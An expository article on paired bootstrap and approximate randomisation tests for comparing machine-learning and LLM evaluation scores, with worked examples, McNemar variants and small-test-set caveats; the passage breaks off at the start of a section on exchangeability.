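# Bootstrap and permutation tests for comparing machine-learning evaluation scores, and the representative-sample assumption

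## What a test of a score difference is meant to decide

Machine-learning researchers usually compare two systems by giving both the same inputs, scoring the outputs and reporting the two scores. The systems may be translation programs, search engines or large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. An *item* is one test input, such as a question, sentence or programming task, together with its score. The *test set* is the set of items used in the comparison, and a *benchmark* is a published test set with a scoring rule.

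The system with the higher score is not always the better one. A different choice of test items might have favoured the other system, and an LLM that answers a question correctly on one run may get it wrong on the next. Significance tests are the standard way to judge whether a gap is larger than such chance variation would easily produce. Two of them, the paired bootstrap and the approximate randomisation test, suit machine learning because they work with almost any scoring rule. The bootstrap redraws the items at random, and the randomisation test swaps the two systems' results at random.

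Many researchers compare scores without a significance test. For *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (2018), Dror, Baumer and colleagues reviewed 180 experimental papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing, and found that only 63 included such a test. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), leaderboards that rank models by average score alone have the same fault, because they treat every gap as meaningful.

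Suppose systems A and B answer the same 200 questions, and each answer is either right or wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 130 | 70 | 200 |

On the same 200 questions, system A scores 70% and system B scores 65%. The *score difference*, A's score minus B's, is 5 percentage points, or ten questions. Is A the better system, or might B have scored higher on another 200 questions?

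### The sampling distribution and the standard error

Suppose someone wrote 200 new questions of the same kind and ran both systems again. A might now score 67% and B 68%. Over many such question sets, the score differences would scatter around some central value. The distribution of these differences is called the *sampling distribution* of the score difference, and its standard deviation is the *standard error*. In practice, the tester has only one question set and has to estimate this distribution from it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does this for LLM evaluations by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population.

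For an average, the arithmetic is short. If the items are independent draws, the variance of their sum is *n* times the variance of one item's score. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves

variance of the average = (variance of one item's score) / *n*

and the standard error is the square root of that. When every score is 0 or 1 and a share *p* of the answers is right, the variance of one item's score is *p*(1 − *p*). For A this is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the square root of 0.21/200 gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. For B it is about 3.4 points. With more than a hundred or so items, the sampling distribution of an average is also close to the bell-shaped normal curve, on which about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre.

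### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

*A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Smucker, Allan and Carterette, 2007) describes three ingredients of a significance test. The first is a quantity for judging the two systems, here the score difference. The second is the distribution that quantity would have under a *null hypothesis*, the assumption of no difference that the tester tries to reject. The third is a *p-value*, computed from the first two, which is the probability of a score difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds.

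The null hypothesis varies between tests. In the calculation below, the null hypothesis is that A and B would score the same on average over the whole population of questions. A two-sided p-value counts large gaps in either direction. Other tests, such as the one in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, use the null hypothesis that A is no better than B and count only gaps in A's favour. This halves the p-value when the null distribution is symmetric and A is ahead.

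Suppose first that the tester has only the two totals, 70% and 65%, and treats them as results from two separate sets of 200 questions each. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.21/200 + 0.2275/200), about 4.7 points. The observed 5-point gap is 1.07 standard errors from zero. The two-sided p-value is about 0.29, meaning that two equally good systems would show a gap of 5 points or more in about 29% of such comparisons.

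The calculation that gives 0.29 assumes that A and B are equally good (the null hypothesis), so 0.29 cannot be the probability that they are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in its list of 25. A large p-value is also not evidence that the gap is zero, since many other values of the true gap would fit the same data as well or better. These mistakes are common even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies.

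A *confidence interval* gives a better idea of the size of the difference. It is a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The usual 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about −4 to +14 points. The 95% describes the method over many uses, since any single interval either contains the true difference or does not.

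A comparison of two systems should test the difference between their scores directly, rather than check whether their separate intervals overlap. A's interval runs from about 64% to 76% and B's from 58% to 72%, but this overlap doesn't rule out a difference between them. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.03.

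### What pairing adds

The calculation so far ignores the fact that A and B answered the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to show why this matters. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that B is better.

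A *paired comparison* uses both systems' results on each item, not just their two averages. Its advantage comes from one formula, in which A and B stand for the two systems' scores on a randomly drawn item:

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2cov(A, B)

The covariance, cov(A, B), is positive when the two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items. In the example, both are right on 60% of the questions. If their results were independent, both would be right on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%. The covariance is therefore 0.60 − 0.455 = 0.145, and the variance of the difference on one item is 0.21 + 0.2275 − 2 × 0.145 = 0.1475, about a third of the unpaired figure. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.7 points.

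| Analysis of the same 5-point gap | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.7 points | −4.2 to +14.2 | 0.29 |
| Paired | 2.7 points | −0.3 to +10.3 | 0.07 |

These p-values use the normal approximation. We can get the same result without the covariance by scoring each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The score is 0 on 170 questions, so the whole gap comes from the other 30, which split 20 to 10. The blog post *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc* makes the same point when it explains that a paired test can ignore the pairs where nothing changed.

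The paired standard error is smaller here because the two systems tend to get the same questions right. If the scores stayed at 70% and 65% but A alone were right on 60 questions and B alone on 50, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would rise to 5.2 points, more than the unpaired one. Real systems rarely have a negative covariance. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured correlations (covariances rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) between programs that picked out grammatical relations in text. Two programs built on different methods had a median correlation of 0.38 over ten comparisons, one of which was just below zero. Among variants of a single program, all 40 correlations were positive and 37 were at least 0.50. When the two systems have equal standard errors, ignoring a correlation of 0.50 makes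 the standard error of the difference 41% too large, and ignoring one of 0.80 more than doubles it.

Scores from current LLMs are often correlated in the same way. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference is often close to the variance of one model's score, as it would be if the two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation in the example, 0.66, is a little higher. For models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a gap must be about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test and about 8 points in a paired test. Pairing requires no extra model runs, and the tester only needs to keep the item-by-item results.

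### False positives, false negatives and power

Researchers commonly call a difference *statistically significant* when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05. The paired result, with a p-value of 0.07, is not significant at that threshold. A *false positive*, or type I error, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and a *false negative*, or type II error, is a nonsignificant result when it is false. A threshold of 0.05 limits the false positive rate to 5% over many uses of the test, but only if the test's other assumptions hold. This rate is not the probability that a particular significant result is a false positive.

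*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose that A truly is 5 points better than B and that the two agree as often as they do in the example. A paired test on 200 questions would then reach p < 0.05 a little less than half the time. The 0.07 is therefore weak ground for declaring the systems equal. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a paired test needs, which for one answer per question comes to

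*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × var(A − B) / (gap to detect)²

where 1.96 belongs to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to a power of 80%. For the example this is 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.05², or roughly 460 questions. Without pairing, each system would need nearly 1,400. Small gaps are expensive because the gap enters as a square: in Miller's own worked case, with a variance of 1/9, detecting 3 points takes 969 questions.

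Very large test sets have the opposite problem. With the example's variance, an observed gap of half a point would reach p = 0.05 on about 23,000 questions, though a gap that small may not matter in practice. A small p-value is evidence that the gap is not zero, and readers can use the confidence interval to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

### Why F1 and BLEU need resampling

Accuracy is an average of item scores, so a one-line formula gives its standard error. Many other common scores are *corpus-level metrics*, computed from totals over the whole test set. F1 is the usual one for tasks where a system has to find things, such as the names of people in news articles. It combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the system found) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). BLEU, a machine translation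 score, counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in human translations, pools the counts over the test set, and penalizes output that is too short. Dror and colleagues found F-scores in 78 of the 196 long papers at the 2017 conference, more than any other measure.

Suppose a test set has two documents. In the first, a system finds the only name and reports no others, so F1 is 1.0. In the second, it finds 10 names correctly, reports 10 that are wrong and misses 10, so F1 is 0.5. The average of the two scores is 0.75. Pooled over both documents, F1 is 22/42, or 0.52, because the longer document supplies most of the counts. A new sample of documents would change both the numerator and the denominator of pooled F1, so the simple rule for the variance of a sum no longer applies.

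Resampling estimates the distribution of the score difference without a formula, by generating thousands of artificial versions of the results and recomputing the difference on each. Pairing matters just as much with resampling. Yeh compared two methods with precisions of 49% and 64%. A chi-squared test, which treats the two sets of results as independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while a randomisation test on the same data gave one below 0.04.

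Resampling is not always necessary. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many questions. Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who has studied significance tests in language processing, remarked in a comment on *p-values, CDF’s, NLP etc* that a formula may be enough even for BLEU on a large test set, because BLEU's sampling distribution approaches a normal distribution as the test set grows, apart from one kink in the length penalty. Resampling still has the practical advantage that the same procedure works for every metric.

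### Two claims that a gap can support

Someone who reports that A beat B by 5 points may mean either of two things. The first is a *fixed-benchmark claim*, which is only about performance on these 200 questions. If each system gives the same answers on every run, we can check the claim by counting correct answers, 140 for A and 130 for B. Chance matters only if the answers vary from run to run. Such a claim is sometimes enough. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions the authorities publish, so a candidate has to know only those questions.

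The second is a *population claim*, about the *target population*, which is all the inputs the claim covers, usually those the system will meet in use. A company choosing between A and B wants to know whether such a claim is true, because its customers will ask questions that aren't in the test. The standard errors of 4.7 and 2.7 points both describe how the gap would vary from one set of 200 questions to another, so they bear on this claim, but only if the 200 questions are a *representative sample*, one whose score difference departs from the population's only by chance, as in a random draw. If A's advantage comes from arithmetic questions and the customers seldom ask any, adding more questions of the same kind will shrink the p-value without showing which system is better for those customers.

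NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in *New Report*, a summary published in February 2026. It calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy", and warns that common ways of reporting results mix the two. The choice of test also matters, because the paired bootstrap relies on a representative sample, while the randomisation test doesn't need one if the conclusion is limited to the items tested.

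## The paired bootstrap, step by step

The *bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron proposed in 1979, estimates a sampling distribution from a single test set by treating it as the whole population and drawing new samples from it. To compare systems A and B, the tester uses the 200 test questions in place of all the questions users might ask, because only the results on those 200 are known. A computer can draw thousands of new question sets from those 200 questions in seconds.

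A *resample*, a set drawn this way, relates to the test set roughly as the test set relates to the population. If the gap in a typical resample differs from the test set's gap by about 3 points, the test set's gap probably differs from the population's by about 3 points too.

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, introduces the method as a substitute for repeated testing on new sentences. A tester could translate 300 sentences drawn at random from all the sentences in the world, compute BLEU, and repeat this with new sentences perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores would show how much BLEU varies between test sets of that size. Because this would mean translating 300,000 sentences to evaluate one system, Koehn instead draws every set, with replacement, from the same 300 sentences. He explicitly assumes that this works as well as drawing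 from an infinite supply.

The draws are *with replacement*, so each question goes back into the pool after it is drawn. Without replacement, drawing 200 questions from 200 would always give the original set. With replacement, a given question is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37% and appears more than once in the rest. Resampling this way is the same as sampling from an infinite population in which both systems are right on 60% of questions, both are wrong on 25%, only A is right on 10% and only B is right on 5%.

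That imagined population contains only what is in the test set. If the test set has too many arithmetic questions, the resamples will too, on average. The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* therefore gives a representative sample as the method's one assumption. Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, call the sample a "proxy" for the population.

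### The algorithm

For two systems and a test set of *n* items, the paired bootstrap has four steps.

1. Score both systems on the test set and compute the observed difference, δ.
2. Draw *n* items at random with replacement. For each item drawn, take both systems' results on it.
3. Compute both systems' scores on the resample, using the metric's usual formula, and store the difference, δ*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The number of repetitions is *B*, usually between 1,000 and 100,000.

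Step 2 makes the bootstrap paired by using the same resampled questions for both systems. A hard question that both got wrong counts against both each time it is drawn, so it cannot create a gap between them. If the tester drew one set of questions for A and another for B, the differences would have the unpaired standard error of 4.7 points instead of 2.7.

Step 3 makes the paired bootstrap work for any metric. The systems do not have to run again, and usually the scoring program does not either. *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) points out that it is enough to store a few counts per sentence and add them up over each resample. For F1, these are the number of correct answers in the reference, the number of answers the system gave, and the number it got right. For BLEU, they are the lengths of the output and reference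 and the counts of matching word sequences.

Here are three resamples that the 200 questions could produce.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | A's score | B's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test set** | 120 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 |
| Resample 1 | 117 | 23 | 8 | 52 | 70.0% | 62.5% | +7.5 |
| Resample 2 | 124 | 15 | 16 | 45 | 69.5% | 70.0% | −0.5 |
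| Resample 3 | 121 | 21 | 11 | 47 | 71.0% | 66.0% | +5.0 |

After thousands of repetitions, the stored differences form a bell-shaped distribution centred on 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. This standard deviation is the paired standard error, obtained without the formula. For a metric as simple as accuracy, probability theory gives the exact distribution, and the percentages below are the values that a simulation approaches as *B* grows.

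### Counting wins

Koehn counts how many resamples each system scores higher in. If one system scores higher in at least 95% of them, he concludes that it is better "with 95% statistical significance".

In the example, A is ahead in about 96.1% of resamples, the two tie in 1.3%, and B is ahead in 2.6%, so by this rule A is the better system.

The 96.1% is a share of the resamples, not the probability that A is better. So far the tester has not assumed that the systems are equal. To judge how easily chance could produce this figure, the tester has to compare it with what two equal systems would produce.

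### The percentile interval

The tester can also sort the stored differences and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, which is 25 at each end with 1,000 resamples. The range of the remaining differences is the 95% *percentile interval*. In the example, it runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points, so the data are compatible with a slight advantage for B, no difference, or a 10-point advantage for A.

B is ahead in 2.6% of resamples, only just more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at its lower end. Because these percentages are so close and accuracy on 200 questions moves in steps of half a point, some runs of 10,000 resamples will put the lower end at exactly 0.

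Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, argues that the confidence interval should replace the significance test as the usual way to report a comparison, because it keeps the size of the gap in view. In one example, he compares five programs that judge the sentiment of laptop reviews. The observed gap between two of them, BERT SPC and MemNet, was almost 5 points of accuracy, with an interval from 1.3 to about 8 points. A test would have shown only that the gap was significant, while the interval also shows that the true gap may be too small to matter. Since MemNet is the smaller model, Bestgen suggests comparing the two again on new data. In the same study, MemNet differed significantly from a third program and a fourth program did not differ significantly from that third one, although the lower ends of the two intervals were almost identical.

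His intervals use a refinement called BCa (*bias-corrected and accelerated*), which moves the cut-off points from 2.5% and 97.5% to allow for a heap that is lopsided or off-centre. Estimating these corrections requires a reasonable number of items.

### A p-value from the shifted differences

Computing a p-value requires the distribution of the score difference under the null hypothesis. The resamples don't provide this directly because they come from a test set on which A is 5 points ahead, so their score differences centre on 5, not 0.

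The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of the stored differences from each of them, which centres the distribution on zero without changing its shape. Riezler and Maxwell take this "shift" method from a textbook by Eric Noreen. The tester then counts how many shifted values are at least as far from zero as the observed gap. In the example, a shifted value counts if it is at most −5 or at least +5, which corresponds to an original resampled gap of 0 or less, or of 10 or more. About 3.9% of resamples have a gap of 0 or less and 4.1% have a gap of 10 or more, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.08.

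The normal approximation earlier gave 0.07. The bootstrap p-value differs because the resampled gap changes in half-point steps. About 2.7% of resamples land exactly on 0 or 10 points, and the bootstrap p-value includes all of them because it covers gaps at least as large as the observed one. The normal approximation uses a smooth curve, which in effect counts only half of them.

For a metric that averages item scores, the tester can shift the item differences instead of the results. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that subtracts the average gap from every item's difference before resampling. In the example, the 20 questions that only A got right then count +0.95 each, the 10 that only B got right count −1.05 each, and the other 170 count −0.05 each. These 200 values average zero, so they represent a population in which neither system is better. The library reports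 a bootstrap confidence interval with the p-value.

In a two-sided test, the p-value depends on whether you subtract the mean before or after taking the absolute value. Riezler and Maxwell's pseudocode takes the absolute value of each resampled difference first and then subtracts the mean. If A's lead falls to 0 in a resample, the difference is far from the 5-point centre, but subtracting the mean from 0 gives a negative number, so the resample never counts. Only resamples with unusually large gaps count. In the example, this gives a p-value of about 0.03, while subtracting the mean first gives the two-sided value of 0.08.

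The shift also assumes that the bootstrap distribution would have the same shape if the null hypothesis were true. Riezler and Maxwell quote Noreen's warning that a bootstrap test may reject the null hypothesis only because this shape is wrong, even though the true difference is zero.

### Counting differences above twice the observed one

Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a shorter rule. They count the resamples in which A's lead, δ*, is more than twice the observed lead, δ, and divide by *B*. The rule follows from the shift because a shifted difference, δ* − δ, is surprising if it exceeds δ, which is the same as δ* > 2δ.

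In the example, the threshold 2δ is 10 points. About 4.1% of resamples reach it, so the one-sided p-value is 0.04. The textbook chapter's pseudocode counts differences equal to 2δ as well as those above it, which matches the definition of a p-value. Counting only larger differences would exclude resamples with a gap of exactly 10 points and give 0.03. With BLEU, exact ties are rare, so the choice makes almost no difference.

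The rule subtracts the observed difference, whereas the shift subtracts the mean of the resampled differences. These are the same for accuracy and other averages, apart from the randomness of the simulation, but they can differ for corpus-level metrics. For example, a system's pooled F1 was 0.52 on the earlier test set of two documents. A resample contains the short, perfect document twice with probability 1/4 (F1 of 1.0), the long one twice with probability 1/4 (0.5), and one of each with probability 1/2 (0.52). The mean is 0.64, well above the observed 0.52. The gap is extreme with only two documents and shrinks quickly as the test set grows. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention this discrepancy in a footnote as one of three sources of error in the p-value, along with the finite number of resamples and the assumption that the resamples reflect the population.

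The rule also gives a result close to Koehn's win count. If the distribution of resampled gaps is symmetric around the observed gap δ, as many resamples fall below 0 as above 2δ, because both points are δ away from the centre. This is why the share of resamples in which A fails to win (3.9%) nearly equals the share in which A's lead at least doubles (4.1%). The distribution becomes symmetric as the test set grows, but it may be lopsided when the test set is small.

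### Why the win count declares a winner

| Way of reading the same resamples | Result | At the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resamples in which A is ahead | 96.1% | Above 95%, so A is better |
| Percentile interval | −0.5 to +10.5 points | Includes 0 |
| Shifted p-value, two-sided | 0.08 | Above 0.05 |
| Share of resamples at or above 2δ, one-sided | 0.04 | Below 0.05 |

The win count and the 95% interval disagree because they use different tail sizes. A 95% win count allows A's lead to disappear in up to 5% of the resamples, all in one tail, while the 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. A's lead disappears in 3.9% of the resamples, so the win count favours A but the interval still includes zero. The two-sided p-value adds the two tails together and is compared with 5%, which is nearly equivalent to using the interval. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' rule is one-sided, so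 it agrees with the win count. For the win count to match a two-sided test at 5%, its threshold should be 97.5%.

The right threshold depends on what the tester would have done if B had come out ahead. If B is an older system that stays in use unless A beats it, only a false verdict for A matters, and a one-sided test is reasonable. In most comparisons, a false verdict for B matters too. Koehn's rule can declare either system the winner. Two equally good systems would each pass the 95% mark on about 5% of test sets, so the rule would declare a winner between them about 10% of the time.

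### Koehn's check on 100 test sets

Koehn tested his assumption on systems whose true scores he could closely estimate. He used Europarl, a collection of parallel texts in 11 European languages, and set aside 30,000 sentences for testing. To get several systems without arbitrary design choices, he trained the same translation method on different source languages, always translating into English. The Spanish and Danish systems therefore translated versions of the same sentences, and he could score both against the same English reference. On all 30,000 sentences, the Spanish system had a BLEU score of 28.9%, which he treated as its true score.

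He then divided the 30,000 sentences into 100 test sets of 300, spreading each set across the whole corpus because neighbouring sentences tend to be similarly hard to translate. For each set he drew 1,000 resamples and computed a 95% interval for the Spanish system's BLEU. The first interval was 26.5 to 30.7 and the second was 27.5 to 33.0. The near-true score of 28.9 was inside 97 of the 100 intervals.

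That is good support for the bootstrap at this size, but 100 trials cannot measure coverage precisely, and a count of 97 is consistent with a true coverage anywhere from roughly 92% to 99%. The test sets were also representative by construction, because they came from the same text that defined the true score. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues later found that a significant result is a much less reliable guide when the new text is of a different kind.

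To compare systems, Koehn applied the win-count rule to each of 100 test sets. The Spanish system's true lead over the Danish one was 2.0 BLEU points, and the rule detected it in 65 of the sets. It detected a smaller gap much less often.

| Share of test sets with a 95% win count | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish over Danish (true gap 2.0) | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
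| Portuguese over Danish (true gap 0.5) | 7%, and 2% for the wrong system | 12%, and 1% for the wrong system | 10% | 30% |

Koehn was not surprised by the single error at 300 sentences, because he expected 1 in 20 conclusions to be wrong at the 95% level. This confuses the false positive rate with the share of significant results that are wrong. For the Portuguese and Danish systems, that share was 1 in 13 at 300 sentences and about 2 in 9 at 100 sentences, because the gap between the systems was so small that correct significant results were also rare.

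Across nine pairs of systems and all test set sizes, 98% of the conclusions with a win count between 95% and 97.9% were correct, as were 95% of those between 90% and 94.9%. Koehn takes this to mean that the method is, if anything, cautious. But the figures depend on the pairs he chose. All nine had a real gap, between 0.5 and 5.1 points, so the experiment could not show how often the method would declare a winner between two equally good systems.

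### How many resamples

The number of resamples, *B*, controls only the randomness of the simulation. If the true share of some event among all possible resamples is *p*, the share in a run of *B* resamples has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *B*)

In the example, random resampling gives the p-value of 0.08 a standard error of about 0.009 with 1,000 resamples, 0.003 with 10,000 and 0.001 with 100,000. The win count of 96.1% is close enough to its 95% threshold for this error to matter. With 1,000 resamples, about one run in 25 would fall below the threshold, and the tester would draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. With 10,000, this practically never happens.

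The recommended number of resamples varies with the purpose. Bestgen cites 1,000 to 5,000 as enough for a 95% interval, though he used 10,000 himself. O'Connor (2018) advises 10,000 to 100,000 in the lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*. Since resampling stored counts takes little compute, there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000. A tester should also fix the random seed so that others get the same figure. Beyond a certain point, more resamples will not narrow the interval, because its width reflects the 200 questions and only more questions can reduce it.

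A related detail concerns very small p-values. If none of 10,000 resamples is as extreme as the observed gap, dividing the count by *B* gives a p-value of exactly zero, which would mean that the result is impossible under the null hypothesis. Riezler and Maxwell instead compute

*p* = (*c* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

where *c* is the number of resamples at least as extreme as the observed gap. The formula counts the observed result as one more resample, so the smallest possible p-value with 10,000 resamples is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Chandrahas accordingly recommends a larger *B* when the p-value is very small. For ordinary values the correction hardly matters. The textbook chapter has an example with 47 extreme resamples out of 10,000, which gives 0.0047 without the correction and 0.0048 with it.

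### Small test sets

The theory behind the bootstrap concerns large samples. O'Connor's slides include a theorem that, under certain conditions, the coverage of a 95% bootstrap interval approaches 95% as the sample size *n* grows, with an error of order 1/√*n*. The theorem guarantees little for a test set of 20 or 50 items, and drawing more resamples doesn't help, because so few items represent the population poorly.

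If two systems agree on 26 of 30 questions and A alone is right on the other 4, no resample can favour B, because the test set has no question on which B does better. A is ahead in 98.6% of resamples, and the 95% percentile interval runs from about 3 to 27 points, which excludes zero. But the evidence is only four disagreements, and if the systems were equally good, all four would favour the same system with probability 1/8. The distribution of resampled leads is also skewed. A's lead falls to zero in 1.4% of resamples but at least doubles in 3.9%, so the win count and the 2δ rule no longer agree.

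Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They mainly argue against using the central limit theorem (CLT), which underlies the usual normal interval. They drew 100 true accuracies, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 artificial test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. For each test set they computed several kinds of interval, including a bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples, and then checked how often each kind contained the true accuracy.

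Both the normal and the bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller test sets. In a second simulation, where two models answered the same questions, the intervals from every method except the Bayesian ones contained the true value much less often than intended on small test sets. The bootstrap intervals were also too narrow for F1, a metric for which testers often use the bootstrap because no simple formula exists. The first simulation included many accuracies close to 0 or 1, where these intervals perform worst, so the shortfall in coverage would probably be smaller for two systems scoring 70% and 65%.

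*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates more versions of the bootstrap, including BCa, on right-or-wrong scores, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5. Nearly all gave intervals that contained the true value less often than stated. For paired right-or-wrong scores, as in the running example, no version reached its stated coverage even at 100 items. The smooth bootstrap held its coverage on the other two kinds of score, but its intervals became too wide as the test set grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

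Many current tests are that small. Bowyer and colleagues list the mathematics competition AIME, with 15 problems, and MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning contests. Larger benchmarks are often split into categories with a few dozen items each, so comparisons within a category have the same problem.

The failure is clearest when all items have the same score. If a model answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, every resample also contains 20 correct answers. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers do not prove that the model never errs. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem with the normal interval, whose standard error is zero when every answer is right.

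The paired bootstrap interval also shrinks to a single point when the two systems get the same score on every item, even if both are often wrong. Every item then has a difference of 0, so every resample does too, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. But two systems whose scores differ on 10% of all questions would still get the same scores on all 20 questions of a test set about 12% of the time.

For right-or-wrong scores, better intervals are available without resampling. For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both intervals have a lower limit of about 84%. For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the correlation between the two systems.

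Arawjo found that a simpler formula by Bonett and Price kept its coverage better in the worst cases and ran much faster. The formula adds one imaginary question that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then computes the ordinary paired interval. For the two systems that agreed on all 20 questions, it gives about −13 to +13 points instead of 0 to 0. For the 30-question example, where A alone was right four times, it gives about −2 to +27 points, which includes zero. For the 200-question example, it gives −0.5 to +10.4, almost the same as the bootstrap.

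## The approximate randomisation test, step by step

The approximate randomisation test keeps the 200 questions as they are and reassigns the two results on each question between the systems, whereas the bootstrap builds new test sets by resampling the questions. Its null hypothesis is that the results are independent of the labels "A" and "B", so someone who saw the two results on a question without labels could only guess which system had produced which. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) justifies this null on the grounds that if the results are independent of the labels, there is no reason to prefer one system to the other.

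Under this hypothesis, a question that A got right and B got wrong was equally likely to have the opposite result. Swapping the two results therefore gives a data set exactly as probable as the real one. By generating thousands of such data sets, the tester can see how large a gap between A and B can arise by chance if the hypothesis is true.

### The algorithm

1. Score both systems on the test set and compute the observed difference, δ.
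2. For each item, toss a fair coin. On heads, swap the two systems' results on that item. On tails, leave them.
3. Recompute both systems' scores with the metric's usual formula, and store the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *R* times, and count the number *c* of stored differences that are at least as far from zero as δ. The two-sided p-value is (*c* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

Results never leave their item, so the comparison stays paired. For BLEU, Riezler and Maxwell swap a sentence's stored counts as one bundle.

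The stored differences need no shifting because their distribution is already centred on zero. For every pattern of swaps, reversing all the coin flips gives the same difference with the opposite sign.

### The example as a series of coin flips

On 170 of the 200 questions, both systems were right or both were wrong, so swapping their results doesn't change A's lead. After the coin tosses, A alone is right on *k* of the other 30 questions and B alone on the remaining 30 − *k*, so A leads by 2*k* − 30 questions. In the real results, *k* is 20 and the lead is 10.

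A gap of at least 10 questions in either direction requires *k* to be 20 or more, or 10 or less. The probability of that many heads or tails in 30 tosses is

*p* = 2 × 53,009,102 / 2³⁰ = 0.099

where 53,009,102 is the number of ways to get 20 or more heads. Statisticians call this calculation the *exact McNemar test*, after Quinn McNemar, who proposed a test for paired yes-or-no data in 1947. It needs no simulation, and 10,000 random shuffles would give the same figure to within about 0.003, their standard error. A tester who counts only gaps in A's favour gets half the value, 0.049, which is just under the usual threshold.

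The bootstrap p-value on the same data was 0.08. Most of the difference between the two p-values comes from the size of the steps in the lead. Each swap moves a question from one system to the other, which changes the lead by two, so a shuffled lead can be 8, 10 or 12 but never 9 or 11. A resampled lead can take any whole value. Because the shuffled lead has fewer possible values, each one is more probable, and 5.6% of shuffles tie with the observed lead, compared with 2.7% of resamples. Both p-values include all the ties. If they included only half, they would be 0.071 for the randomisation test and 0.066 for the bootstrap.

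*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends counting half the ties, which gives a *mid-p* value. Software may also use a normal approximation, with or without a continuity correction that brings its result closer to that of the exact test.

| Calculation for the 20–10 split | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Exact McNemar test (all possible swaps) | 0.099 |
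| Normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.100 |
| Paired bootstrap, shifted | 0.080 |
| Mid-p version of the exact test | 0.071 |
| Normal approximation without correction | 0.068 |

The Python library that Chandrahas describes uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and the corrected approximation above that, so its McNemar function would return 0.100 here. None of the five values is below 0.05, but with a slightly larger gap, the choice of version could determine whether the difference is significant at that level.

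### Why the exact test limits false positives

Two results on an item are *exchangeable* if swapping their labels leaves their joint probability unchanged. When answers are either right or wrong, this means "only A is right" is as probable as "only B is right".

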